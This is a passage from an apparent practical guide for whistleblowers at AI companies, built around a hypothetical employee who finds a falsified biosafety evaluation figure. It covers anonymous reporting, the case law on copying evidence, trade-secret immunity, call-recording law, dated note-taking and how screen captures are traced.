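4. If the lawyer wants to exchange messages, they connect on Signal during the call and compare safety numbers.
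5. She turns off notification previews and checks for linked devices.

The phone company will have a record that she called a law firm for 25 minutes. Her employer would need legal process to get it, and it wouldn't show what she said. AIWI would avoid any personal device she has ever used for work. That seems stricter than an ordinary call requires, because device management alone doesn't let an employer listen to personal calls. But if her employer has installed other monitoring software on her phone, she should borrow another phone.

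### A report from someone who must stay unnamed

Now suppose that Mara is in the United States on a work visa and can't risk losing her job. After taking advice, she decides to report to the EU AI Office without giving her name. She needs to keep the report separate from everything else she does:

1. She uses a laptop that has never had a work account on it and that she doesn't take to the office. If she can't afford a second one, AIWI provides preconfigured devices to people in need.
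2. On her home connection, she downloads Tor Browser from the Tor Project's official website. For more protection, she can start the laptop from a USB stick with Tails, an operating system that sends its traffic through Tor and by default leaves nothing on the computer.
3. She finds the reporting tool through the European Commission's official website.
4. She writes the report in the form itself, and says where the company keeps the original record instead of attaching a copy.
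5. She writes the receipt code on paper, checks it, and gives her lawyer a copy in a sealed envelope.
6. She checks the mailbox every Sunday evening from the same laptop, and doesn't log in to any personal account in that session.

Only six people saw the raw result, so she should ask her lawyer before answering any question that might narrow down who she is. She also shouldn't call the AI Office from her usual phone to ask whether the report arrived, because even one call would link that phone to the report.

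### When extra precautions cause more mistakes

Each extra precaution gives Mara something else to forget or get wrong. Suppose she has a 3% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. Her chance of making at least one is then about 6% with two steps and about 26% with ten. The real figures are unknown, and a lost receipt does less harm than a report sent from the wrong account. Tech Worker Handbook warns that people are more likely to make mistakes under stress, and whistleblowers are usually under a lot of it.

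A precaution is worth adding if she can say who would learn what without it. Tor hides her internet address from the AI Office, which helps with an anonymous report. It does almost nothing for a conversation with a lawyer who knows her name, and spending two weeks learning to use it could make her miss a filing deadline. A second phone can also fail to protect her if she carries it everywhere with her usual one, because location records could show the two moving together and connect them.

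Mara can practise before she sends anything sensitive. She might use Signal with a friend for a few weeks, or submit a harmless test report to GlobaLeaks' public demonstration site and use the receipt to return to it. If she still finds the more complex set-up confusing, she may be safer letting her lawyer make the report without naming her. The recipient can then send questions to the lawyer, and Mara only has to keep her conversation with the lawyer confidential.

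## Deciding what may lawfully be copied

Mara can now reach her lawyer safely, and she has to decide what to send. A law that protects her report doesn't automatically protect how she gathered the evidence, so she could be right about the 13 and still lose her job for downloading documents. Lawyers call it self-help discovery when an employee copies company documents as evidence outside any court process, and judges disagree about how much of it to tolerate.

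In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that the law protected an employee's warning but not the way he gathered evidence for it. Evans, a technology teacher, warned his school that its new computer network was insecure, then broke into it to prove the point. The court held that the school could discipline him for the break-in.

American employers can even use misconduct they discover after firing someone. Suppose the company fires Mara for her report and six months later finds that she had emailed herself the trial transcripts. If it can show that it would have fired anyone for that, she usually can't get her job back, and her back pay stops on the day of the discovery.

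### The Niswander and Quinlan factors

Kathleen Niswander handled insurance claims from home and had joined a lawsuit accusing her employer of paying women less. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might be "even remotely helpful". She had none about pay, but she sent them files that reminded her of times she believed her supervisor had retaliated against her. Some of the files contained policyholders' personal information. When the company found out, it fired her.

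In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, weighed six factors and sided with the company. Niswander had access to the files through her job and gave them only to her lawyers, which helped her a little. But she had searched them for evidence to use against the company, they proved nothing by themselves, and she could have written down the incidents instead. Her lawyers had made a broad request for documents, but that didn't change the result. The judges said their analysis would have been different if the files had reasonably supported her pay claim, or if she had reasonably believed that they did.

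Joyce Quinlan won a similar case in New Jersey. She was a human resources director at Curtiss-Wright, a manufacturer, and believed the company had passed her over for promotion because she was a woman. According to Littler, a law firm that represents employers, she copied more than 1,800 pages, some with colleagues' salaries and Social Security numbers, and gave them to her lawyer. The company learned about the copying during her lawsuit but kept her on and gave her a raise. It fired her only after she copied her supervisor's performance review and her lawyer used it to question him under oath. In 2010 the state's Supreme Court reinstated a judgment of $10,649,117, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *New Jersey Supreme Court Answers a Document Dilemma*.

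| Subject | Niswander's six factors | Quinlan's seven factors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 1. How the employee obtained the document | 1. How the employee came to have it |
| Recipient | 2. Who received it | 2. What the employee did with it |
| Content | 3. How confidential it is, and how relevant to the claim | 3. How strong the employer's interest in secrecy is |
| Purpose and effect | 4. Why the employee handed it over, and whether a formal demand in a lawsuit required it | 5. How relevant it is, compared with the disruption its disclosure causes |
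| Company policy | 5. What the privacy policy covers | 4. Whether the employee broke a clear policy |
| Alternatives | 6. Whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking the policy | 6. How good the employee's reason for copying it was |
| Wider consequences | None | 7. How the ruling would affect the aims of discrimination law and the balance between employers' and employees' rights |

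Both tests favour an employee who received a document in the course of her work, gave it only to her lawyer, needed it for her claim and had no other good way to preserve it. Neither test gives the factors fixed weights, so an employee can't calculate the result in advance.

Two cases that the Sixth Circuit compared show how much the first two factors can matter. An employee named O'Day searched his supervisor's desk on the evening he was passed over for a promotion, copied a list ranking staff for layoffs and showed it to a colleague who was on it. O'Day lost his case. Kempcke, a manager at Monsanto, came across documents on his company-issued computer that suggested a plan to push out older managers. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them, and an appeals court let his retaliation claim go ahead.

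Quinlan won a large sum, but on narrow grounds. The company could lawfully have fired her for taking the documents, but not for her lawyer's use of the review in her case. If the jury had thought the company was punishing her for taking them, it could have decided against her. The court warned that "the risk of self-help is high".

Both tests come from discrimination law, and neither binds a court in California. They also cover only what an employer may do to an employee, not what a prosecutor may do. Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk at a New Jersey school board, gave her lawyer 367 confidential student records, including 69 originals, for a suit about her working conditions. The board told the county prosecutor, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct.

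In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court let the prosecution continue because *Quinlan* gave no immunity from criminal law. Saavedra could still argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to take the records. A dissenting judge complained that the law left whistleblowers "playing Russian roulette with their careers or their liberty". He had a point, since a worker has to act before she can know how a court will balance the factors.

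### Eleven gigabytes and a wheelbarrow

Mary Cafasso accused General Dynamics, a defence contractor, of defrauding the government. The National Law Review (2011) reports that she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data after learning that the company would eliminate her job. She looked at the file names but opened none of the documents, which ran to tens of thousands of pages. The company sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and won.

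On appeal, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, saw "some merit" in an exception for whistleblowers but didn't decide whether to adopt one. Cafasso would have lost anyway, because an employee relying on such an exception would have to justify why removing the documents was reasonably necessary, and she could hardly do that for files she hadn't read.

A federal court in Virginia had taken a harder line in 2007. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings*, it applied California law and enforced a confidentiality agreement against a former employee who said he was a whistleblower. The judge wrote that public policy did not authorise disgruntled employees "to pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents". He worried that confidentiality agreements would become worthless if employees could take documents in bulk and think of a lawsuit later.

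But in 2012 a federal court in California refused to strike out documents that whistleblowers at Masimo, a medical device company, had attached to their complaint. The whistleblowers had taken only what was relevant to the alleged fraud. Volume alone isn't decisive, as Quinlan's 1,800 pages show, but a person who takes a lot has more to justify.

### What happened to Matthew Erhart

The ruling most useful to Mara concerns Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, an online bank in San Diego. Erhart came to believe the bank was misleading its regulators and contacted the SEC twice in early 2015. He emailed confidential files to his personal Gmail account, printed customers' account details and internal audit reports, and downloaded other files to his own computer. They included messages from the bank's main regulator, parts of loan files and details of wire transfers.

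On 5 March his supervisor suddenly resigned. Erhart went on leave the next day, fearing that the bank would destroy his records. For safekeeping, he emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers. He also contacted the regulator, copied more files to a USB drive, and opened some of the bank's documents on his girlfriend's computer. In October he sued the bank for retaliation. *The New York Times* covered the suit, shares in the bank's parent company fell 30%, and a few days later the bank sued him.

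In *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (Southern District of California, 2017), the bank asked Judge Cynthia Bashant to throw out Erhart's whistleblower defences before trial. She considered each act separately. She ruled that the bank could not enforce its confidentiality agreement against him for giving information to the SEC or the banking regulator. Whether the agreement covered his copying of files depended on whether he had needed them to support his allegations. He said he had chosen each file carefully and had properly opened it in the course of his work. Bashant had seen lists of the files and thought many appeared related to the allegations, so she left the question to a jury.

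The judge also left the jury to decide about his disclosures to his mother and girlfriend. If he had sent the spreadsheet to protect relevant information that he reasonably thought was at risk of being destroyed, the bank could not enforce the agreement over it. The judge relied partly on a 2016 case in which an employee had forwarded selected documents to a home email account that she shared with her husband. That employee had reasonably feared that the company would shred the documents, and the company had told her to gather information for her internal complaint.

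Bashant held that none of the statutes Erhart relied on protected leaks to the press, but the bank hadn't shown that he had given a reporter anything confidential. He could include confidential information in his public complaint only if he reasonably needed it to make his case. She rejected four of his defences outright because the laws he named, including a credit-reporting law, did not protect whistleblowers.

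At the 2022 trial, the jury rejected all six of the bank's claims, including breach of contract and computer fraud, according to the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023). The jury awarded Erhart $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation, though a second jury refused him punitive damages. He couldn't claim lost wages because he hadn't given the bank an estimate of them before trial. Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict* (2023) reports that the court also awarded him $2.4 million for his lawyers' fees.

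The bank had also sued his mother and his former girlfriend. In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the jury could treat those lawsuits as evidence of the bank's hostility towards him. It upheld the verdict almost ten years after he sent the spreadsheet.

Erhart's victory doesn't prove that all his copying was lawful. The jury could have rejected the contract claim because it thought the bank had suffered no loss, and the appeal ruling is not a binding precedent. But Mara's lawyer should expect a Californian court to ask, as Bashant did, whether the employee reasonably needed each document. Mara should not send anything to her mother. Without taking any files, she could write the regulator a summary like Erhart's, which ran to 10 to 15 pages.

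No published decision appears to apply these tests to a whistleblower at a frontier AI company. But AI companies do sue over copying. In August 2025, xAI sued former engineer Xuechen Li for allegedly taking confidential files about Grok before joining OpenAI. That dispute is about competition, so it doesn't settle what a whistleblower may take.

### Who may receive a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what Mara works with would qualify. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers three kinds of disclosure:

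- to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer, if she makes it in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law
- in a document filed in a lawsuit or other proceeding, if she files it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record
- to her lawyer and in court, if she sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, provided she files anything containing the secret under seal and discloses it no further without a court order

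The list does not include journalists, friends, campaigners or other AI companies. The officials listed are most naturally read as American ones, so the immunity may not cover a trade secret that Mara sends to the EU AI Office. Because of the word "solely", the company could also argue that she had lost the immunity if she gave her lawyer a file partly to get a better severance payment.

The immunity protects Mara only from liability under trade-secret law, so the company could still fire her or sue her for breach of contract. It covers disclosing a secret but doesn't mention collecting one, and the statute expressly does not excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". If Mara guessed a colleague's password and gave her lawyer a file she opened with it, the immunity would not excuse her use of the password.

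She might also have to prove that she qualifies. Timothy Loftus, an employee of the insurer Unum, took boxes of documents from its offices and gave them to his lawyer. When Unum sued him, he asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case, arguing that the immunity protected him. In 2016 the judge refused, since nobody had yet established what the documents contained or how he meant to use them.

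Employers must mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement they make with an employee or contractor, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that does neither can't recover double damages or legal fees from that person under the Act. Mara can check her contract for the notice, and she should show the contract to her lawyer either way.

### Confidentiality agreements and the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC penalised Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over its separation agreements. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's agreements under the rule.

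If Mara's company misled investors with the 13, it can't use her contract to stop her telling the SEC. But the rule gives her no general right to take documents. In Erhart's case, the Southern District of California applied the rule to his contacts with the SEC and considered his copying separately. The rule also wouldn't cover a report to another agency about public safety, though California's whistleblower laws restrict contracts that would prevent the reports they protect.

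### Computer-misuse law after Van Buren

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he hadn't broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The part of the Act he was charged under prohibits getting into files, folders or databases that are off limits to the user. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, and his bad motive didn't change that.

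If Mara's account gives her access to the raw result as part of her job, opening it to help her lawyer is unlikely to be a federal crime. She could commit one by borrowing a colleague's login, getting past an access restriction, or logging in after the company has suspended her and withdrawn her access. The Supreme Court left open whether a written policy, without a technical barrier, can put a folder off limits.

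California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, goes further and can punish someone who knowingly accesses data and then takes or copies it without permission. The Ninth Circuit held in 2015 that this can include a person with a valid password. The law exempts acts reasonably necessary to an employee's work, but a company would argue that copying evidence for a lawyer isn't part of the employee's job.

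Deleting files creates a separate problem. BofI accused Erhart of deleting hundreds of files from his work laptop, and relied on a part of the federal Act that deals with damage to computers and data. *Van Buren* does not help someone accused of causing that kind of damage. Mara should ask her lawyer before she deletes anything, even personal photographs, from the laptop she has to return.

### Recording a call

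Suppose Mara's manager phones and tells her to drop the subject if she wants to keep her job. Federal law requires only one participant's consent, so she could record the call unless she intended to commit a crime or a civil wrong. But California law would also require her manager's consent. A first offence can bring a fine of up to $2,500 and up to a year in jail, and the manager could sue her for $5,000 or more. She also couldn't normally use the recording as evidence.

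California's recording law makes an exception for people gathering evidence of certain serious crimes, such as extortion, bribery or violent felonies, but reporting a false safety figure is not one of them. A whistleblower can't avoid the law by calling from another state. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with Californian clients. When the participants are in different places, the safe course is to follow the strictest law that might apply.

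European rules also vary. Secretly recording a private conversation is a crime in Germany. In Britain, an employee who secretly records a meeting she is part of usually commits no offence, and an employment tribunal may accept the recording as evidence. Her employer may still treat the recording as misconduct.

Mara can ask for permission to record or, as soon as the call ends, write down what her manager said. If the company recorded the meeting, she only needs to tell her lawyer that the recording exists.

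### How Europe treats the same copying

Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive deals with copying more directly than any of the American rules. A person who makes a protected report isn't liable for acquiring or accessing the information in it if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was necessary to reveal a breach. This protection doesn't apply if the acquisition or access was a "self-standing criminal offence", meaning a crime in its own right, in which case national criminal law applies.

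According to its introductory text, the Directive would protect, for example, a worker who copied documents she could lawfully open, or who took them off the premises in breach of her contract. It would also protect a worker who looked at a colleague's emails or at files she didn't normally use, provided this broke only civil, administrative or employment rules. Crimes such as hacking and physical trespass remain punishable.

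Article 21 also makes reporting a trade secret lawful if the report meets the Directive's conditions. Those conditions allow some disclosures to the public, which the American immunity does not. But a European colleague of Mara's would not be protected if she copied material that wasn't needed to reveal the breach. She should ask a local lawyer how her country has put the Article into law.

### Sorting what an AI company holds

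The courts developed their tests in cases about personnel files and bank records, and some material at an AI company is far more dangerous to copy. The table sorts this company material using the courts' questions about relevance, confidentiality and alternatives. In every row, "consider" means "consider after taking legal advice".

| Material | What to tell an investigator | Whether to copy it |
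|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | The test, model version, date, recorded figure and location of the original | Consider a summary page, but not the transcripts |
| Safety memos | The author, recipients, date and decision | Consider it if the memo arrived in the normal course of work |
| Chat threads | The channel, dates, participants and important remarks | Consider the few relevant messages, but not the whole channel |
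| User data | The dataset's name, roughly how many people it covers and what the company did with it | No |
| Source code | The repository, file and version | No |
| Model weights | The model's name and version | Never |
| Security flaws | The system affected, the possible harm and who knows about it | No, and leave out the steps for exploiting the flaw |
| Hazardous technical detail | The general subject and the test that produced it | No |

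A description can be as useful as a copy. Suppose an engineer finds that someone disabled a safety filter and that the company then told a regulator it was on. Version-control software gives every saved change to the code its own identifier. If the engineer gives an investigator that identifier and the name of the repository, the investigator can demand that exact version and the record of who made the change.

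The same applies to users' data. If a company trained a model on conversations that it had promised not to use, an investigator would know what to demand from the name of the training dataset and the dates. Copying the conversations would expose those users a second time. It could also break privacy law, and the company could then claim to be the one protecting its customers.

No ordinary safety complaint requires a copy of the model weights. Even an allegation that the company lets too many people access them requires only the list of permissions, which an investigator can demand. A whistleblower who copied the weights would also have to keep the file secure at home.

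An employee who finds a security flaw may be tempted to prove it by exploiting it, as Evans did at his school. If she notices that an old password still opens a sensitive server, she should report how she noticed it and do nothing more to prove it. If the flaw is urgent, an attacker may find it before anyone fixes it, so she should use the company's normal security channel while her lawyer considers any outside report.

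Mara's transcripts are the hardest case. An investigator may need them to check whether the model gave useful help in 31 trials. But if they leaked, they could help someone build a weapon, and sending them abroad or to a foreign national might break export-control law. She can tell the investigator that the transcripts exist and may contain dangerous instructions. An agency with suitable scientists and secure storage can then get them from the company.

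### Privileged and classified documents

Mara may come across an email in which the company's lawyers discuss the safety report. The privilege in that email belongs to the company, and she can't waive it by deciding that the public ought to know. She should stop reading, make no copy, and tell her lawyer the date, the sender and the general subject, but not the advice itself.

Her lawyer needs that warning. In 2007 the California Supreme Court upheld the disqualification of lawyers who had obtained and used the other side's confidential legal notes. If Mara sent the email without comment, she could lose her lawyer in the middle of the case. The crime-fraud exception to legal privilege might apply, but a judge would decide that. A company lawyer who turns whistleblower faces separate problems and needs a specialist in legal ethics.

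Classified information is government information that officials have formally restricted to protect national security. Some AI companies do classified work, and the staff involved must follow the government's rules as well as their employer's. Removing or disclosing the material without authority can be a serious crime, even if the recipient is a private lawyer or a member of Congress without the right clearance. The trade-secret immunity is not a defence to charges of mishandling classified information.

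Someone in this position shouldn't even describe the document in an ordinary email, since the description may be classified too. Without revealing what she knows, she can ask a lawyer experienced in national security cases how to reach the inspector general of the agency concerned. Inspectors general investigate wrongdoing inside government agencies and have lawful ways to receive classified complaints.

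### A memo, a search and a bulk download

Suppose Mara's manager emails her team a two-page memo telling them to publish 13, and she gives a copy to her lawyer. She received the memo through her work and shared it with no one else. It bears directly on the false figure and contains no user data or technical instructions. The company's policy probably forbids the copying, which counts against her. It also matters whether she could have preserved the evidence another way. If the company keeps all its email for years, she may struggle to show that she needed a copy. If the manager has told the team to delete the memo, her reason is much stronger, and she has a good chance under either test, though no guarantee.

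Now suppose Mara wonders whether the company has altered other results, and spends an evening looking through the cybersecurity team's folders, which her account can open. She finds one suspicious memo and copies it for her lawyer. She has still taken only one document, but she searched for it in folders she had no work reason to open. The Sixth Circuit held such a search against Niswander even though the files were in her own home office. *Van Buren* might protect Mara from a federal hacking charge, but it wouldn't stop the company from firing her. Under the EU Directive she would have a better argument, provided the search wasn't a crime. In California she would do better to tell her lawyer why she suspects other figures are false, and let an investigator look.

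In the third case, she hears that the company may suspend her in the morning and downloads the evaluation team's entire 40-gigabyte shared drive. She plans to give the files to her lawyer and sort through them later. Like Cafasso, she can't explain why she needed documents she hasn't read. Most of them have nothing to do with the 13, and some are the transcripts she had good reason to leave alone. Sending everything to a lawyer doesn't fix this, and the lawyer may not want it. Her fear of losing access is reasonable, but at most it would justify saving the few records she already knows about.

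### Listing documents for a later subpoena

Mara can avoid most of these problems by giving her lawyer a list of exactly what exists and where, so that an agency with subpoena power can demand it. She should write it from memory, on her own device, to avoid adding to the access log. Part of it might read:

> 1. Table of raw results from the biological-risk trials, [month and year], made by [colleague] and stored in the evaluation team's shared folder, [folder name]. I remember it showing 31 positive trials out of 100.
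> 2. Email from [manager] to the team, around [date], with the subject "Final numbers", telling us to publish 13.
> 3. Chat in [channel] over the next two days, in which [colleague] asked why the number had changed. The company may delete chats after [period].
> 4. Access log for item 1, which should show who opened or changed the table. It may expire after six months.

The list separates what she remembers from what she is guessing, and gives the dates by which the evidence might disappear. It contains confidential information too, so she should give it only to her lawyer until they agree on who else needs it.

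The lawyer can use it without waiting for a regulator. A letter telling the company to preserve certain records makes it much harder for the company to claim later that it deleted them innocently. The New Jersey Supreme Court pointed out that Saavedra could have asked a judge to order evidence preserved before she filed her suit. Other states have their own procedures. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and the judge can remove private details or limit who sees them. That would be a far better way to handle the trial transcripts than leaving them in Mara's flat.

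A list has disadvantages. The company learns from a preservation letter that somebody is preparing a complaint, and if the letter mentioned the table of raw results, the company would suspect the six people who had seen it. The lawyer can instead ask the company to preserve all records of the year's biological-risk tests. An arbitration clause in Mara's contract, which would send her dispute to a private arbitrator, may also limit the documents she can demand.

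A regulator may ignore a tip that arrives with no documents. In Erhart's case, Bashant quoted scholars who noted that the SEC received over 3,200 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2013 and argued that documents help it decide which ones deserve attention. This is a good reason to consider copying the two-page memo, but not the shared drive. A precise list also helps, because an official can check it with a single demand to the company.

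The company might destroy the records before anyone demands them, but at least six people saw the raw result, and copies may survive in backups and other people's mailboxes. If someone deletes the table after the lawyer's letter arrives, the access log may record who did it and when, and a judge could let the jury assume that the missing table showed 31.

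## Taking notes, screenshots and photographs

Mara can start a record tonight by writing a dated note of what she saw and heard. She doesn't have to open any company files to write it, so it adds nothing to the access log, and she can still write one after the company has suspended her. AIWI urges insiders to secure evidence before anyone suspects them, because the company may cut off their access or destroy the material. A note preserves much of what Mara knows while her lawyer decides whether she needs to copy anything.

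Some people may tell Mara to write nothing down. Chelsey Glasson, a Google whistleblower, recalls in Tech Worker Handbook's *Documentation* that whistleblowers often get this advice, and that she found it frightening to ignore. According to the guide, lawyers and personnel departments may give it because contracts often ban sharing internal information, and because notes that reach other people may not be legally privileged. Mara should be careful about what she writes and who reads it. But if she writes nothing, she will have only her memory to rely on when somebody contradicts her two years later.

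### What a dated note contains

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Make a Note to the Record* (2018), a guide for American government scientists, recommends recording dates, times, names and job titles, and marking whether the writer knows something directly or heard it from a colleague. Scientists who are forbidden to take notes in a meeting should write down what happened as soon as they are somewhere secure. AI-lab whistleblowers should also record where the meeting took place, when they wrote the note, and the name and location of any document discussed. They should put quotation marks only around words they are sure of.

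Tech Worker Handbook's *Note Taking and Record Keeping* has a template with five questions: what happened, what conversations followed, why the writer is concerned, how the writer is in a position to know, and what evidence exists. The third question is a place to name the law or policy that someone broke, although the same page quotes advice to leave out speculation, opinions and animosity. Mara can follow both by saving her legal theories for the separate document she writes for her lawyer.

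Mara should leave the model's dangerous answers, users' personal details and any advice from the company's lawyers out of her notes. A number from an unpublished test may be a trade secret even if she writes it down from memory, so the note needs the same care as a company document. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests keeping notes on a home computer or personal phone only if they contain nothing classified or confidential. Mara's notes probably won't meet that condition, so she should ask her lawyer how much detail to include and where to keep them.

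Suppose she asks about the published figure and her manager gives her an explanation. Her entry might read:

> I wrote this at home on Thursday 8 October 2026, from 7.30 to 7.50 pm. From about 3.00 to 3.20 pm that day, I met Owen Lasker (head of evaluations, my manager) and Ines Baptista (evaluation engineer) in room 4B. As far as I know, nobody recorded the meeting. I said the raw table for the biological-risk trials showed 31 positives out of 100, and asked why the safety report gives 13. Owen said 18 of them didn't count under the new scoring rule. I asked to see the rule. He said, "It's settled. Leave it alone." Those were his exact words, and the rest is the gist. I saw the raw table myself in mid-September, and I have seen the published report, but I have not seen a new scoring rule. Ines told me after the meeting that the rule changed after the trials ended. She didn't say how she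 knew. My inference is that someone may have changed the rule because of the result, but it could also be a proper correction that nobody told me about. The raw table is in the evaluation team's shared folder, and the calendar invitation for today's meeting is titled "Report follow-up". I have not copied either.

A weak entry about the same meeting might read:

> October. Owen basically admitted they faked the bio numbers, then threatened me. Everyone on the team knows. He has always been a liar and he only cares about the launch.

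If the company later produces a scoring rule that it adopted before the trials began, everything in the first entry will still be true, but the second would make Mara look like someone who accuses people of fraud because she dislikes them. The second entry also gives an investigator nothing to check, whereas the first identifies a rule, the date it changed, a witness and a calendar entry. Quoting "Leave it alone" exactly lets a reader decide whether it was a threat.

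### Second-hand claims

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors that accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. Lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows how hard it was for him to defend claims about events he hadn't seen himself. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from one colleague, Mira Murati. One section concerned a safety board's review of GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever didn't know whether the review had taken place. He hadn't spoken to the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented.

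Sutskever testified that second-hand knowledge can be useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". His answers show that he couldn't vouch for parts of the memo, but not that it was wrong. Mara couldn't vouch for Ines's remark about the scoring rule either. She should keep it in her note under Ines's name, so that an investigator can ask Ines about it.

### Adding to the record and using it later

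If Mara remembers something else the next morning, she should add a new dated entry and leave the old one unchanged, because an entry she has silently improved is worse than one with a mistake in it. She should also record facts that don't flatter her, such as losing her temper in the meeting. In the Tech Worker Handbook, the whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman warns clients never to delete evidence that puts them in a negative light.

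The Tech Worker Handbook also recommends recording the date of each attempt to raise the problem internally and of anything that looks like retaliation. Mara can put these dates on a one-page timeline. If it shows that she questioned the number on 8 October and received her first bad performance review in four years on 20 October, her lawyer can easily see the possible connection. The timeline doesn't prove that one caused the other, so she should also include events that suggest another explanation, such as a missed deadline on 15 October.

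American courts usually treat a private note as hearsay, so a whistleblower can't simply give a jury her note of a meeting as proof of what her manager said. She can use it to refresh her memory before testifying. If she has forgotten the meeting by then, her lawyer may be able to read the note aloud, provided she wrote it while her memory was fresh and can vouch for its accuracy.

The other side can use her notes against her much more freely. According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), the most damaging evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came from the personal notes of the company's president, Greg Brockman. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit if they changed its structure three months later. The judge quoted the notes when she sent the case to trial. In May 2026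 Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about the billion-dollar entry in front of the jury (*Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

Brockman's notes carried weight because he wrote them at the time and apparently for himself. Mara's notes could help her for the same reason. But if she writes that she would love to see Owen fired, or wonders what a settlement might be worth, the company's lawyers may read that to the jury too.

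### Five ways to capture a screen

Sometimes a note isn't enough, and Mara's lawyer may agree that she should keep an image or copy of a particular document. The table compares the usual methods. None of them removes the log entry that Mara may create by opening the document.

| Method | Record it may leave | Policy it may breach | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot on the work machine | An alert, and an image file on the company's laptop | Rules on capturing or storing confidential material | Sharp and easy to read, but easy to crop or alter |
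| Forwarding to a personal account | Sender, recipient, time and contents in the company's mail system | Bans on sending company information to private accounts | Keeps the text and often the attachments, but not all of the original's technical details |
| Printing | Document name, user, printer and time | Rules on printing or removing confidential papers | Readable, but loses spreadsheet formulas and editing history |
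| USB drive | File name, size, user, time and the drive's serial number | Bans on removable storage | A complete file that an expert can compare with the company's |
| Photograph with a separate device | Little on the laptop itself, but the picture may include the viewer's name | Confidentiality rules and any ban on cameras | Shows what was on the screen, but not the file behind it |

The Tech Worker Handbook warns that companies can tell when someone takes a screenshot, though this depends on the software they run. Fortinet, a security software company, says in its *Screenshot templates* documentation that one of its products can detect common screenshot programs on Windows and Mac computers, as well as keyboard shortcuts if the employer turns on keystroke monitoring. Even if a screenshot triggers no alert, the image is first saved on a machine that the company can inspect, and Mara would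 still have to get it off.

Copying a file to a USB drive gives a whistleblower the best evidence, but it also leaves the most detailed record. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* lists what its software collects, including the user, the time, the file's current and previous names, and the drive's make, model and serial number. The software also records the file's hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of the file changes. If a newspaper later published that exact file, her employer could compute its hash and search for the computer that had copied it.

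The same software can record or block printing. By default, it logs activity on Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF and CSV files, even if the files match none of the company's rules for sensitive material. An offline laptop sends its log when it reconnects.

The best way to prove that a file is genuine is therefore also one of the easiest to trace and punish. An investigator can demand the complete file. For a short email or chat message, an image and Mara's testimony may be enough.

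### A photograph is still a copy

A photograph taken with a separate device can avoid the screenshot alert, the print record and the USB entry. But Mara is still taking the same information without permission. Her confidentiality agreement and the courts' tests apply to a photograph as they do to any other copy. The federal law on trade secret theft lists photographing, along with downloading and copying, among the acts it covers. But the crime requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a whistleblower wouldn't normally have that intent.

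In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Silicon Valley engineers accused of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors allege that a couple photographed hundreds of screens over several months, and that one of them took about 24 pictures of the other's work screen the night before they travelled to Iran. The defendants weren't whistleblowers, but a company investigating Mara would see the behaviour alleged here, a person quietly photographing a work screen, before it learned her reason.

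Employers have also started to make photographs easier to trace. Birch (2025), in *General Availability*, describes a Microsoft feature for Word, Excel and PowerPoint that displays the viewer's email address across a document, and optionally the date and time. She says Microsoft added it because its other controls can't stop someone from photographing a screen. Zecurion's *Screen Watermarks and Screen Photo Detector* advertises software that uses a laptop's webcam to detect a smartphone aimed at the screen and then blocks the computer. Zecurion is describing its own product, so its claims about speed and accuracy call for caution, but a whistleblower can't assume that photographs leave no record.

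The access log may still identify someone who photographs files. The Intercept (2025) points out that the more files a person opens, the more likely she is to be the only one who opened all of them. Suppose six people opened the raw table, nine opened the memo and twelve read the chat, but only Mara did all three. Photographs of all three would point to her, even though several people had seen each one.

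### What makes an image usable

Suppose Mara's lawyer agrees that she may photograph a chat in which a colleague asks why the number changed and Owen answers, "Keep it at 13." A close-up of that answer proves very little because it doesn't show what "13" refers to. A useful image shows the whole window, including the channel's name, the participants and the question he was answering. If the conversation doesn't fit on one screen, each picture should overlap the last so a reader can see that nothing is missing.

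Chat programs often display "yesterday" or just a time instead of the full date. If the full date is already on the screen, Mara should include it in the picture. If not, she can write the date in her notes and say how she knows it. She should also note the time zone if her colleagues work in several.

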